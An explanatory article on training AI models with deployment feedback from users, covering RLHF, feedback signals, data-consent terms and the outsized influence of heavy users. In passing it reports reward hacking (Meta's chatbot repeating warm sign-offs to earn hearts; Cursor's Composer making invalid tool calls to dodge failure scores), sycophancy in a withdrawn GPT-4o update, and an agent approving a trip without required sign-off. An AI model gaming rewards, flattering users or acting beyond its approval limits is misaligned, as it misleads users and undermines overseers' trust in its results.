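# Training AI models on deployment feedback, and the weight of heavy users

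## What training on user feedback means

Training on user feedback means adjusting an AI model with signals from the people who use the released product. These signals, called deployment feedback, include thumbs-up clicks, choices between two answers, edits that a programmer keeps and conversations that a customer abandons. Companies that make chatbots, coding tools and agents (models that carry out tasks by running programs or using websites) collect this feedback alongside ratings from paid staff. Some people use these products far more than others and produce far more signals, so a model trained on this feedback may suit them better than it suits everyone else.

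### From predicting text to pleasing annotators

A language model is first trained to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first, the model's guesses are close to random. Training on a very large amount of text adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely and most other words are unlikely.

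This stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text well but does not reliably do what people ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 instead produced a list of further writing assignments, which was a reasonable continuation of the text.

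OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, whose training method became standard in the field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote good answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

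A reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a language model that chases its score too hard ends up with answers that score well and read badly. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, training maximises

expected reward − β × (distance between the new model and the starting model),

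where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities for the same answers differ. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small β lets the reward pull it further.

Lambert writes that by 2026, training for leading models had grown to include many rounds, with rewards from automatic checks of mathematics and code, and that some developers train separate specialist models and merge them. Developers also still use human preference data, which is expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks.

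### When the raters are the product's own users

An annotator rates what the employer assigns, under written instructions, and the employer can check the work, for example by including questions with known answers. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asks them to pick one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no reason to judge carefully. The company also can't test users with known-answer questions, because users choose what to ask.

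Cai and Li describe the resulting noise with one number per user, the attentiveness η, between 0 and 1. If a share p of all people would prefer answer A, the user picks A with probability

1/2 + η × (p − 1/2).

Suppose 80% of people would prefer A. A fully attentive user (η = 1) picks A 80% of the time, a user with η = 0.25 picks it 57.5% of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it half the time. The model describes carelessness well, but it leaves little room for an attentive user who consistently wants something most people do not. Among heavy users, such a user is more troubling than a careless one.

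Users also choose whether to give feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies heart reactions in Meta's chatbot, where about 0.1% of the model's messages receive one. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as a way of saying goodbye. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from those moments. The 0.1% is a share of messages, so it doesn't show whether a few users leave most of the hearts.

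Users also differ in how active they are, and developers had to deal with this before users rated any answers. The InstructGPT prompts came mostly from customers trying out models on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI took at most 200 from any one account, a limit known as a contribution cap. The cap affected only whose prompts entered the data, because paid contractors still judged the answers.

Finally, users rate answers to their own requests. This helps when judging whether an email sounds like its sender, but users who are wrong may prefer answers that tell them they are right. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answer, given the risk of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because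 it was sycophantic.

### The signals and the tests

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up under a recipe that worked. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from behaviour. For example, someone who asks for a train time and then rephrases the question probably did not get what they wanted the first time. Han and colleagues call hearts implicit, but they are explicit under these definitions because a user has to press and hold a message to leave one. Explicit feedback comes only from people who choose to give it, while implicit feedback comes from everyone who uses the product. Implicit feedback is harder to interpret, because a user who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

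On-policy data is generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. Feedback on this data is more useful than feedback on an earlier model's outputs. Lambert notes that people who collect ratings use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models. Live products have an advantage in collecting on-policy data because their users are often reacting to the model the company wants to improve.

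To find out whether a change helped, developers run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions and compares the results. For example, an online shop might show half its visitors a shorter checkout form and compare how many in each group finish buying. Developers often compare retention, the share of users who come back after a set time. Han and colleagues counted a user of Meta's chatbot as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after first using it.

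Any of these measures can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. If a call centre pays staff for short calls, some of them will hang up on customers. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for hearts, their model began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave hearts at the end of a chat, so a warm goodbye was presumably an easy way to earn one.

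### Three ways to be a heavy user

A heavy user is someone far above the median in visits, messages or ratings given, and a person can be a heavy user by one of these measures but not the others. Suppose three people use the same chatbot for a week. Amina opens it six times a day, asks one quick question each time and never rates an answer. Tomas opens it once and sends 300 messages while building a website. Ruth visits twice, sends ten messages and rates every answer.

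| | Visits | Messages | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Tomas | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| Ruth | 2 | 10 | 10 |

If these three were the whole user base, Amina would account for 93% of visits, Tomas for 85% of messages and Ruth for 91% of ratings. From the same week of use, a developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would build a model mostly for Ruth, while one who infers satisfaction from each message would build it mostly for Tomas. A finding about people who visit often is therefore weak evidence about people who rate often, unless someone has checked that the two groups overlap.

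Heavy users are also not necessarily experts. A tax lawyer who asks one hard question a month can judge the answer better than someone who asks for horoscopes many times a day.

OpenAI does not train on data from its business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the API developers use to build on its models, unless the customer opts in. An engineer at a large firm using these products may therefore send more messages than almost anyone without adding to the training data.

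Heavy users are not necessarily lead users, though confusing the two is the most tempting mistake. The economist Eric von Hippel (1988), in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, defines lead users by two traits: they face needs that the rest of the market will face months or years later, and they stand to gain a lot from a solution. If heavy users were lead users, their weight would be an advantage, because a model that drifted towards them would be adapting early to needs that other users would have later.

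But von Hippel identified lead users by criteria other than how much they used a product. In a study of software for designing circuit boards, he and his colleagues first asked expert users where the field was heading, and identified a trend toward denser boards. They then surveyed firms about how dense their boards already were, how dissatisfied they were with existing software and whether they had built their own. Their plan ended with testing the lead users' ideas on ordinary users. Training on raw feedback includes no such test unless the developer adds one.

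Von Hippel's account of ordinary users gives some reason to think that long habit may limit foresight. He cites a 1942 experiment in which people learned a complicated way to solve water-jar puzzles. Of those people, 81% kept using it on puzzles that had a simpler solution, while nobody in the control group used it. None of this evidence comes from users of AI. Some heavy users are surely ahead of the market, but a developer cannot identify them from message counts alone.

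### Why developers want this data anyway

One argument for training on user feedback is that annotators may not want what users want. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while real users have goals and values that the guidelines miss. The contractors behind InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. However, in Meta's training runs, hearts from users generally went together with annotators' ratings of helpfulness, but conflicted with safety.

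Simulated users would be cheaper than either group, and several kinds of AI testing already rely on them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated users resemble human users. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. On a 0–100 index of this resemblance, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the service too favorably.

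The people in that study were paid to play a part, so simulators could differ even more from customers with real money at stake. Newer models may do better, although the study found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. However, *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when testing assistants over several turns of conversation, though comparing two assistants demands less of a simulator than training one. The makers of the coding tool Cursor are more cautious about simulation and train on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues find that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

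The most ambitious argument is that models can learn some lessons only from real use. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that developers now train agents by running thousands of attempts at a task in identical copies of a simulated environment. This suits coding but not winning a court case or building a business, where each attempt happens once, in the world, and the result may take years to arrive. The things a model most needs to know, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model tends to make there, emerge only after release. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week, receive a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and use that rating to learn from the whole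 week.

This is a forecast, and Patel's complaint that the labs are throwing the data away goes too far, since Anthropic, for one, lists users' feedback and the chats of users who have opted in among its training sources. But the essay also identifies the technical fact that makes heavy users matter, which is that updating a model's weights takes far more examples than one person supplies. The systems that learn from use today therefore pool everyone's data and learn the same thing for all, so Amina also gets whatever Ruth or Tomas teaches the model.

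Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their model to a few dozen contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who sent in prompts. They added that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. When users do the rating, the contractors matter less, but the developer still chooses which signals to count, and the users who leave the most of those signals have the most influence on the trained model.

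## How usage becomes training data, according to developers

Developers explain in engineering posts, help pages and terms of service how they turn product usage into training data. Cursor's engineers come closest to describing every step, and other companies describe the steps that Cursor leaves out. Outsiders can rarely check these descriptions, which are still detailed enough to show where a developer's choices give some users more influence than others.

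### From a click to new weights

Suppose Tomas, still building his website, asks a coding assistant for a contact form. The assistant writes one and he accepts it. Ten minutes later he deletes half the code and types, "No, I wanted it on the home page."

GitHub says it may collect data from users of its coding assistant, Copilot, including prompts, the suggestions they accept or change, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs ratings. Chatbot companies keep similar records. According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Meta's privacy policy covers prompts, responses, the actions people ask its AI to take and the feedback they give it.

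The developer then checks whether it may train on the record. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) states that GitHub will stop collecting Tomas's data for training once he switches training off. That promise does not by itself cover data GitHub collected earlier.

The next step is removing personal data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company separates chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, and filters or obscures sensitive details. This protects privacy but may also make heavy users harder to spot. Without an ID, 300 messages from Tomas look much like one message each from 300 people, unless the developer keeps a random code for each account or limits each person's share beforehand. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company does not combine a user's ratings with that user's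 other conversations, so its researchers would struggle to check whether the people who rate most also chat most. Google does record how often each person uses its Gemini chatbot and keeps that record until the person deletes the account, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, though it does not mention using the record to balance training data.

Developers also filter for quality. Meta removes duplicates and low-quality content. Google has human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.

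Discarding some attempts from the training data can teach a model unintended behavior. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded attempts in which Composer, Cursor's coding model, made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not earn a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

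The developer now has to turn the record into something a training algorithm can use. A reviewer's improved answer can serve as an example to imitate, and a choice between two answers can train a reward model. Tomas's deletion and complaint would probably become a low score for the contact form. Someone has to write the rule that assigns this score, and the rule may be wrong, since Tomas might have changed his mind about a form that was what he first asked for.

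User feedback is usually one reward among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards meant to favour answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and that users like. OpenAI says the relative weight of these rewards shapes the model's behaviour, but it does not publish the weights.

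A simplified example shows how much they matter. Suppose a developer scores each answer from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for how much users like it, and combines the two as

total reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × liking,

where w is the weight on users' reactions. A blunt, correct answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for liking. A flattering, partly wrong answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. With w = 0.2, the blunt answer wins by 0.86 to 0.50. With w = 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58, although the users and their ratings are the same. The influence of the people who rate most therefore depends on w as well as on their share of the ratings.

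Some rewards are meant to reflect users' preferences without any user rating an answer. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions with extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Another penalty grows with the length of the work, steeply at first and then more slowly, so an extra step adds more to the penalty on an easy task than on a hard one. These rewards and penalties depend on what Cursor's engineers believe programmers want, so heavy users affect them only by influencing the engineers.

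Before releasing a new version, the developer tests whether it has become worse at anything. Cursor does this with CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two public benchmarks, and the median request is only 390 characters long. CursorBench is a demanding test of professional work, but it is less likely to reveal that a model has become worse for a beginner writing a first program, and its makers are presumably heavy users themselves.

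OpenAI described a broader set of checks in May 2025. It ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding and chat, as well as safety tests. Staff also talked to each new model, which they called "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings can thus be used twice, first as a reward and then as evidence that the reward worked. If the same kind of person leaves most of the ratings both times, the behavior rewarded in training will tend to score well in the test.

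Cursor can complete the whole cycle in about five hours, using billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from interactions with the current version. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version that is being trained. OpenAI, by comparison, made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year. If Cursor ran its cycle around the clock, it would complete about 144 cycles in a month. Someone who opens Cursor once that month would contribute to one or two of them, while a full-time programmer would contribute to dozens.

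### What the signals measure

Tomas accepted the contact form and then deleted half of it, so two signals from the same request conflict. The table compares the main signals. Few developers publish how often each one occurs, so most of the table's frequency entries are qualitative. Many of the possible errors in the table are inferences from how the signal works.

| Signal | What it measures | How often it occurs | How soon it arrives | What can falsify it |
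|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user approves of an answer | Rarely, in Replit's experience | Usually within minutes | Flattery, or raters who differ from other users |
| Emoji reaction | A warm response to a message | About 0.1% of messages for hearts in Meta's chatbot | Usually within minutes | Goodbyes and emotional moments |
| Paired choice | Which of two answers the user prefers | Only when the developer shows two answers | Once the user has compared them | Careless clicks, or a preference for length and style |
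| Accepted code | Whether a suggestion looks usable | Potentially at every suggestion | Seconds | Users who accept first and read later |
| Surviving code | Whether an edit remains in the project | Potentially after every accepted edit | Minutes to days | Abandoned projects, where nobody deletes anything |
| Rephrasing | Whether the first answer missed the point | Whenever users try again | The next message | Users who are refining their own idea |
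| Regeneration | Whether the user wants another answer | Whenever users press the button | Seconds to minutes | Curiosity, or a wish for several options |
| Abandonment | Whether the user gave up | Every conversation stops at some point | Hours, to be sure the user has left | Users who left because they had what they needed |
| Return visits | Whether the product is worth using again | The developer can check every account | 8 to 14 days in Meta's measure | Habit, or an employer who requires the product |

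ZenML, a company that keeps a database of AI systems in commercial use, summarized a talk by Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. According to the summary, pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button felt to users like "screaming into the void". Replit learned more from rollbacks, in which a user returns the project to an earlier state. Users have their own reason to roll back because it helps them immediately. Replit also treats messages such as "you didn't do what I want" as a warning.

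A developer who replaces buttons with behaviour therefore shifts influence from people like Ruth to people like Tomas.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to work longer before a user returns, so users would give fewer judgements, each of a finished piece of work. Each judgement would also be harder to trace to the step that caused it.

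### Whose data the terms let in

Consent rules determine who can appear in this data. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that users can turn it off.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their chats. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a reversal of the default. Anthropic previously trained on chats only if the user had enabled it, and now it may do so unless the user disables it.

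On April 24, 2026, GitHub also began training Copilot models on data from individual customers unless they opt out. It had built its first models from public data and hand-written code samples, and later added data from Microsoft employees.

Meta's training data includes people's interactions with its AI features. In the EU, these can include messages that people choose to share with those features, according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that users outside Brazil and Europe could not opt out but could delete chats to keep them out of future training.

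| Company | Training on individuals' use | How long the company keeps data | What it leaves out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | No stated period for training data | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and API |
| Anthropic | Users must choose, and can change the setting later | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Claude for Work, Government, Education and API |
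| Google (Gemini) | On while the Keep Activity setting is on | 18 months by default, up to three years for chats that reviewers have read, 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Temporary chats; different terms may cover work and school accounts |
| Meta | Interactions with AI features feed training | No stated period | No business plans listed |
| GitHub (Copilot) | On by default for Free, Pro and Pro+ | No stated period | Business and Enterprise |

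Deleting a chat does not always remove it from a company's data. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Once Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

Explicit feedback often overrides the settings. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A Gemini user who sends feedback with Keep Activity off also shares up to the last 24 hours of chats with Google, including uploaded files. Anthropic otherwise leaves business customers' chats out of training, but it may train on chats they report with the thumbs button, according to the commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?*

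These exceptions give frequent raters extra influence. Suppose Amina, Tomas and Ruth all use ChatGPT and all opt out of training. Amina never rates an answer, so none of her 42 messages can enter the training data. Ruth rates every answer, so OpenAI may use everything she writes. Tomas rates one answer, and if all 300 of his messages are in that conversation, OpenAI may use all of them.

Excluding business plans has a larger effect on which users remain. In a hypothetical product with 100 users, 20 work at companies with business plans and send 100 messages a week each. Another 10 send as many on personal plans, and the other 70 send five each.

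| Group | Messages a week | Share of all use | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 business users | 2,000 | 60% | 0% |
| 10 intensive personal users | 1,000 | 30% | 74% |
| 70 occasional personal users | 350 | 10% | 26% |

These invented numbers show how an exclusion meant to protect companies can make a small group of personal users dominate the data. The ten intensive personal users account for less than a third of the messages before the exclusion and almost three quarters afterwards, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

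Personal plans include some professional work. Anthropic's consumer terms cover its coding agent, Claude Code, when someone uses it through a Pro or Max account, so a freelance programmer's sessions may enter the training data. OpenAI may train on personal-account sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even when the user has turned training off.

Some beginners are also missing from the training data. Heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that GitHub's change does not affect students and teachers with free access to Copilot Pro. The companies' terms also don't state how many people opt out, or whether those people use the products more or less than average. A developer can reweight the data it has, but that data contains no examples from the people left out.

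### Loops that leave the weights unchanged

A developer can also learn from use without retraining the model, by changing the agent's instructions or tools. Microsoft offers this in Foundry, its platform for building agents. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* gives the example of an agent that handles business travel requests. The agent approved a $4,800 trip without the required sign-off because it never checked the department's budget. If a developer adds a rule about costs to fix this, the agent might start escalating emergency trips that it used to handle correctly.

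Foundry's optimizer uses a separate model to read records of failed runs, diagnose what went wrong and propose changes to the agent's instructions, skills (files of instructions for particular tasks), tool definitions or choice of model. The optimizer scores each proposal on the same set of tests, and a developer decides whether to release the best one. Microsoft found that using a stronger model for the diagnosis improved results more than any other single change. Developers read user feedback and decide whether to add new tests, but the feedback does not go directly into the optimizer.

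A newer Foundry feature, Skill Optimization, does use feedback directly. In *Learning agent skills from production traces*, Komma, Kim and colleagues describe a shop's agent that promised a customer a full $33 refund, although the shop's policy called for a $5 fee. The feature samples recent records of the agent's work, along with any feedback, and looks for repeated mistakes and useful habits. A model writes lessons from them and must support each lesson with a quotation from the record. Another step turns the lessons into new or revised skills. If the developer has set up an evaluation, Foundry tests the skills on records it did not learn from, and the developer then decides whether to use them.

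The new skills raised agents' scores by an average of 9.2 points on Microsoft's internal benchmarks. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reported in November that the optimizer was still in preview.

Heavy users probably have extra influence here too, though Microsoft did not measure it. A customer who sends many requests is more likely to appear in the sample, and their problems are more likely to look like a pattern. Microsoft has also seen proposed fixes pass the tests but make the agent worse on requests the tests did not include, which is a particular risk for people with unusual needs. But the harm stays within one company's agent, and a developer can read the new instructions and restore the old ones. Composer 2, by contrast, starts from a model with about a trillion weights, and nobody can review changes to those line by line.

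Replit uses records of past work to find and test improvements to its agent. Its staff log each rollback and look for points to which many users return, so engineers know where to investigate. They also turn anonymised records into plain-English specifications for ViBench, a public benchmark, according to another ZenML summary. The agent must build a working application from the specification alone. In Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, presents the benchmark alongside a continuing cycle of offline and live evaluation. People who build many applications with Replit probably supply more of the material for both the improvements and the tests.

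Cursor is exploring versions of Composer trained for particular organisations or kinds of work. A company's most active programmers might still shape its version more than their colleagues do, but they would have less effect on people outside the company.

ChatGPT can store details about a user and draw on them in later conversations with that user only. OpenAI has separate settings for memory and training. If a user leaves memory on and training off, ChatGPT can adapt to their preferences without changing the answers other people receive.

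## Who uses the models most and who gives feedback

A small share of people account for much of chatbot use, and only some users ever rate an answer. Companies publish a good deal about use but very little about ratings. The research on both subjects doesn't involve training a model on the data, so it provides only indirect evidence about training.

### How unequal use is

By July 2025, 700 million people a week were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages, or about 26 each. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from Free, Plus and Pro accounts, one from each sampled conversation. The sample excluded users under 18, logged-out users, deleted chats and anyone who had opted out of training. Because of the last exclusion, it represents the chats OpenAI may train on better than it represents everything people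 ask.

People who signed up for ChatGPT earlier send more messages a day than people who joined later, and the rate has risen within every sign-up group. The researchers attribute the rise to better models and to users gradually finding new things to ask. They published the rates as an index, without absolute numbers. They also divided by the number of people still active each week, so people who stopped using ChatGPT are no longer counted.

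Chatterji and colleagues also drew two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. One weighted people by how much they wrote, and the other included at most six messages from each person. Comparing the two could show how much heavy users affect estimates of what people want, but the researchers used the samples mainly to study differences between groups such as occupations.

OpenAI's figures on unequal use are clearer for business customers. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a worker at the 95th percentile sends 6 times as many messages as the median worker. Among people who work in data analysis, the gap in use of ChatGPT's data-analysis tool is 16-fold.

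These ratios do not show what share of all messages the top users send. A rough estimate is possible if message counts follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve. If the 95th percentile is r times the median, then

σ = ln r / 1.645, and the share sent by the top 5% = Φ(σ − 1.645),

where σ is the width of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

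| Kind of message | 95th percentile relative to median | Estimated share sent by the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 6 times | 29% |
| Creative media | 8 times | 35% |
| How-to guidance; information gathering | 9 times | 38% |
| Analysis and calculations | 10 times | 40% |
| Writing and communication | 11 times | 43% |
| Coding | 17 times | 53% |

The ratios are OpenAI's, but the shares depend on the assumed curve and would be higher if a few workers send far more than it predicts. The gap is wider for each individual task than for the total, presumably because different workers use the models heavily for different tasks. A model could therefore learn coding mostly from one small group and writing mostly from another.

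Heavy users may account for even more of the text than of the messages. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* reports that leading firms now generate 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many in April 2025. The number of messages explains only 36% of the gap, and the rest comes from more complex requests and longer outputs. Leading firms also send 16 times as many messages per worker to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

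OpenAI does not train on these business customers' data by default. The figures show how unequally people use the same tool at work, but OpenAI has not published comparable figures for the personal accounts it does train on.

### Heavy users differ from the start

Giving heavy users extra weight would matter less if they were just ordinary users with more practice, because everyone else would come to want the same things. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested this idea on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general chatbot, by following about 12,000 apparently new users for up to six months in 2024. They defined the most active group as people who used the chatbot on at least 26 days.

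These heavy users wrote longer sentences and held more conversations per day. Programming made up 8.9% of their conversations, compared with 5.1% for people active on ten days or fewer, while travel made up 1.2%, compared with 3.2%. They also appeared to complete more of their tasks, but that result is uncertain. A language model judged completion, and two human annotators checking the same conversations agreed only 62% of the time. The model often marked a conversation as incomplete when the user had said only "Hi", so the measure partly reflects how concrete a request was.

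Most of these differences were present in people's first conversations. An individual's messages became only 6–10% more complex over time, and differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as the changes within a person. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) similarly found that users in another set of chat logs settled into their ways of phrasing requests within three to five conversations.

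Heavy users' tasks are an unreliable guide to what the wider public will want next. During 2024, Bing Copilot's users as a whole moved towards the heavy users' behaviour because newcomers arrived with different habits. This supports the idea that heavy users are ahead of everyone else. But ChatGPT's users moved away from professional tasks between June 2024 and June 2025, as the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to existing users changing what they did.

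The Economic Index report *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) studied a week of conversations from February 2026 and separated people who had signed up at least six months earlier from everyone else. Some of the people with older accounts may visit rarely, so the comparison is evidence about tenure and only indirect evidence about heavy use.

The experienced users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that they were also 8.7 points less likely to hand over a task with a plain instruction, and more likely to work through it with Claude in several rounds. The longest-standing users' requests included AI research and revising manuscripts. Newer users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food.

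Claude judged experienced users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often than less experienced users'. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same task, and 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but acknowledges that early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with and that people who got poor results may have left. In the Bing Copilot study, individual users' completion rates rose by 2% at most, which favours the last two explanations.

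If a developer trains on conversations that seem to have gone well, experienced users will supply more than their share of the good examples.

ChatGPT's audience has also changed since launch. In the first few months, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names, but by June 2025, 48% did. Among adults who gave their age, users under 26 sent nearly half of the messages.

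OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names made up more than half of the users whose gender OpenAI could infer. Users under 35 still sent the most messages, but older users were gaining share. Many of the countries that rose fastest in messages per person were outside ChatGPT's established markets. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, extends the series to September. It breaks messages down by age, type of name, region and topic, but its charts do not separate heavy users from light ones.

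A developer that reuses feedback from 2023 is training on a different group of users from the one it serves now, no matter how evenly it weights the people in the old data.

### Emotional use

Heavy users can also differ from one another. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined log analysis, a survey and a randomised trial to study people who use ChatGPT for affection, comfort or company.

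The logs came from Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers defined a power user as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on even one day, and kept that person in the group for the rest of the study. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users, so this group is far narrower than the top 5% of workers at a company. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users.

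A language model checked more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone "honey". Every cue was more common in power users' conversations than in the comparison group's, and some, including pet names, were more than twice as common.

Most power users showed few emotional cues. Among roughly 6,000 who mostly spoke English, the typical user triggered most of the classifiers for these cues in fewer than 1% of conversations. The highest tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of users produce a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, but do not give the exact share. Message counts alone would not distinguish these people from power users who practise Spanish or ask for recipes.

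The survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users and other respondents gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed, but few people in either group considered it a friend. Among about 400 people whose answers the researchers could match to enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional cues. People chose whether to respond, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode at first worked only on phones.

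The researchers also followed power users over time. Levels of emotional cues stayed steady or fell for most of them but rose for a small group. The logs aren't enough to determine whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

In the trial, 981 people completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use.

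On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialising less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, and had less problematic use. People who discussed personal topics were lonelier than those who had open-ended chats, but they were less dependent and had less problematic use. These differences faded among people who used ChatGPT longer. Adjusting for time makes the results harder to attribute to voice or topic, because either may have affected how long people talked.

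All the findings about heavy use are correlations, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. Those who used it longest reported more dependence, more problematic use and a larger fall in socialising. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was modest (−0.217). People who socialised less before the trial also tended to use ChatGPT more (a correlation of −0.09), so some of the link may exist because socialising less leads people to use it more.

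Nobody in this project examined ratings or training, but the rare heart reactions in Meta's chatbot cluster in emotional conversations. If the most emotional heavy users also leave the most hearts, they would have extra influence on training both because they talk more and because they react more often.

### What open chat logs show

Outsiders can measure how conversations divide among users only when someone releases the logs. The main source is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats. It contains about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, an average of about five each. Visitors did not need an account, so researchers treat each address as a person.

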